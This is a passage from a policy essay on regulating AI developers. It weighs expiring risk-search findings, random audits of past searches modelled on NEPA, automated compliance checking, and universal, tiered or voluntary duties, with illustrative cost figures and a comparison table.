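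Findings should expire after a few months or when the system changes substantially, and the rules should have expiry dates too. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that any threshold written into law must be easy to change, because a measure that works today, such as pretraining compute, may not work in a year. If a rule ends after three years unless lawmakers renew it, someone has to ask whether the searches it requires have found anything. Renewal also gives the rule's opponents a regular chance to end it, so lawmakers might let the thresholds expire but keep the basic duty.

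**Audits of past searches.** GAO found in 2014, 44 years after NEPA took effect, that most agencies it examined did not routinely track what their reviews cost, and that information about the benefits was largely qualitative. An AI law could avoid this by requiring companies to record each search's hours and cost, the length of any delay, and what they changed as a result. Every year, auditors could pick some two-year-old searches at random and compare the harms listed with what later happened.

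Automation could make all of this cheaper. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that human experts can't keep pace with large and constantly changing AI systems, so software will have to check compliance with many of the rules. Software can detect that a model has gained a new tool and that its last search has therefore expired. But it can also write long, fluent assessments that nobody reads, and this would remove the effort that is the main natural limit on box-ticking.

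### A universal, tiered or voluntary duty

Suppose companies in one country release 10,000 new or substantially changed AI products a year. If a full search costs $200,000, searching all of them would cost $2 billion. If every product got a $5,000 screen and 1% went on to a full search, the total would be $70 million. These numbers are invented, but the 1% is about the share of federal actions that get a full environmental impact statement.

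| | Cost | Coverage | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal duty | Very high, and heaviest for small firms | Complete on paper, but probably shallow | Poor, because no regulator could read all the results |
| Tiered duty | Moderate | Good if the triggers work, though some dangerous products will pass the screen | Fairly good for the few full searches, with random checks on the rest |
| Voluntary norm | Whatever each company chooses | Mostly companies that already care | Almost none, apart from reputation |

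The number of full searches matters most for enforcement. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models developers will release with training runs within a factor of ten of the largest so far. The median is 14 to 16, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. An office with a few dozen specialists could read that many reports properly and argue with the people who wrote them. Because this threshold moves with the largest run, the number of models above it should stay fairly stable. It still needs to be combined with a capability trigger to catch smaller models with a dangerous skill.

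Under a voluntary norm, people may write more frankly because no regulator will read the result. Such a norm also suits academic researchers and hobbyists, whom a regulator could hardly keep track of and whose funders or publishers can ask for a search. It suits frontier developers poorly, because a company that searches thoroughly and delays a release can lose customers to one that doesn't. None of the 12 companies' frameworks scored in December 2025 contained a substantial promise to look for unknown risks.

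A tiered duty therefore seems best for commercial developers, with a screen that a small firm can complete in an afternoon. The full search should be compulsory for the most capable models and for products that reach a named danger level, whoever makes them. Honest screening will be the hardest part to enforce. A company that hides a serious result should face a much larger penalty than one that reports it and asks for help.
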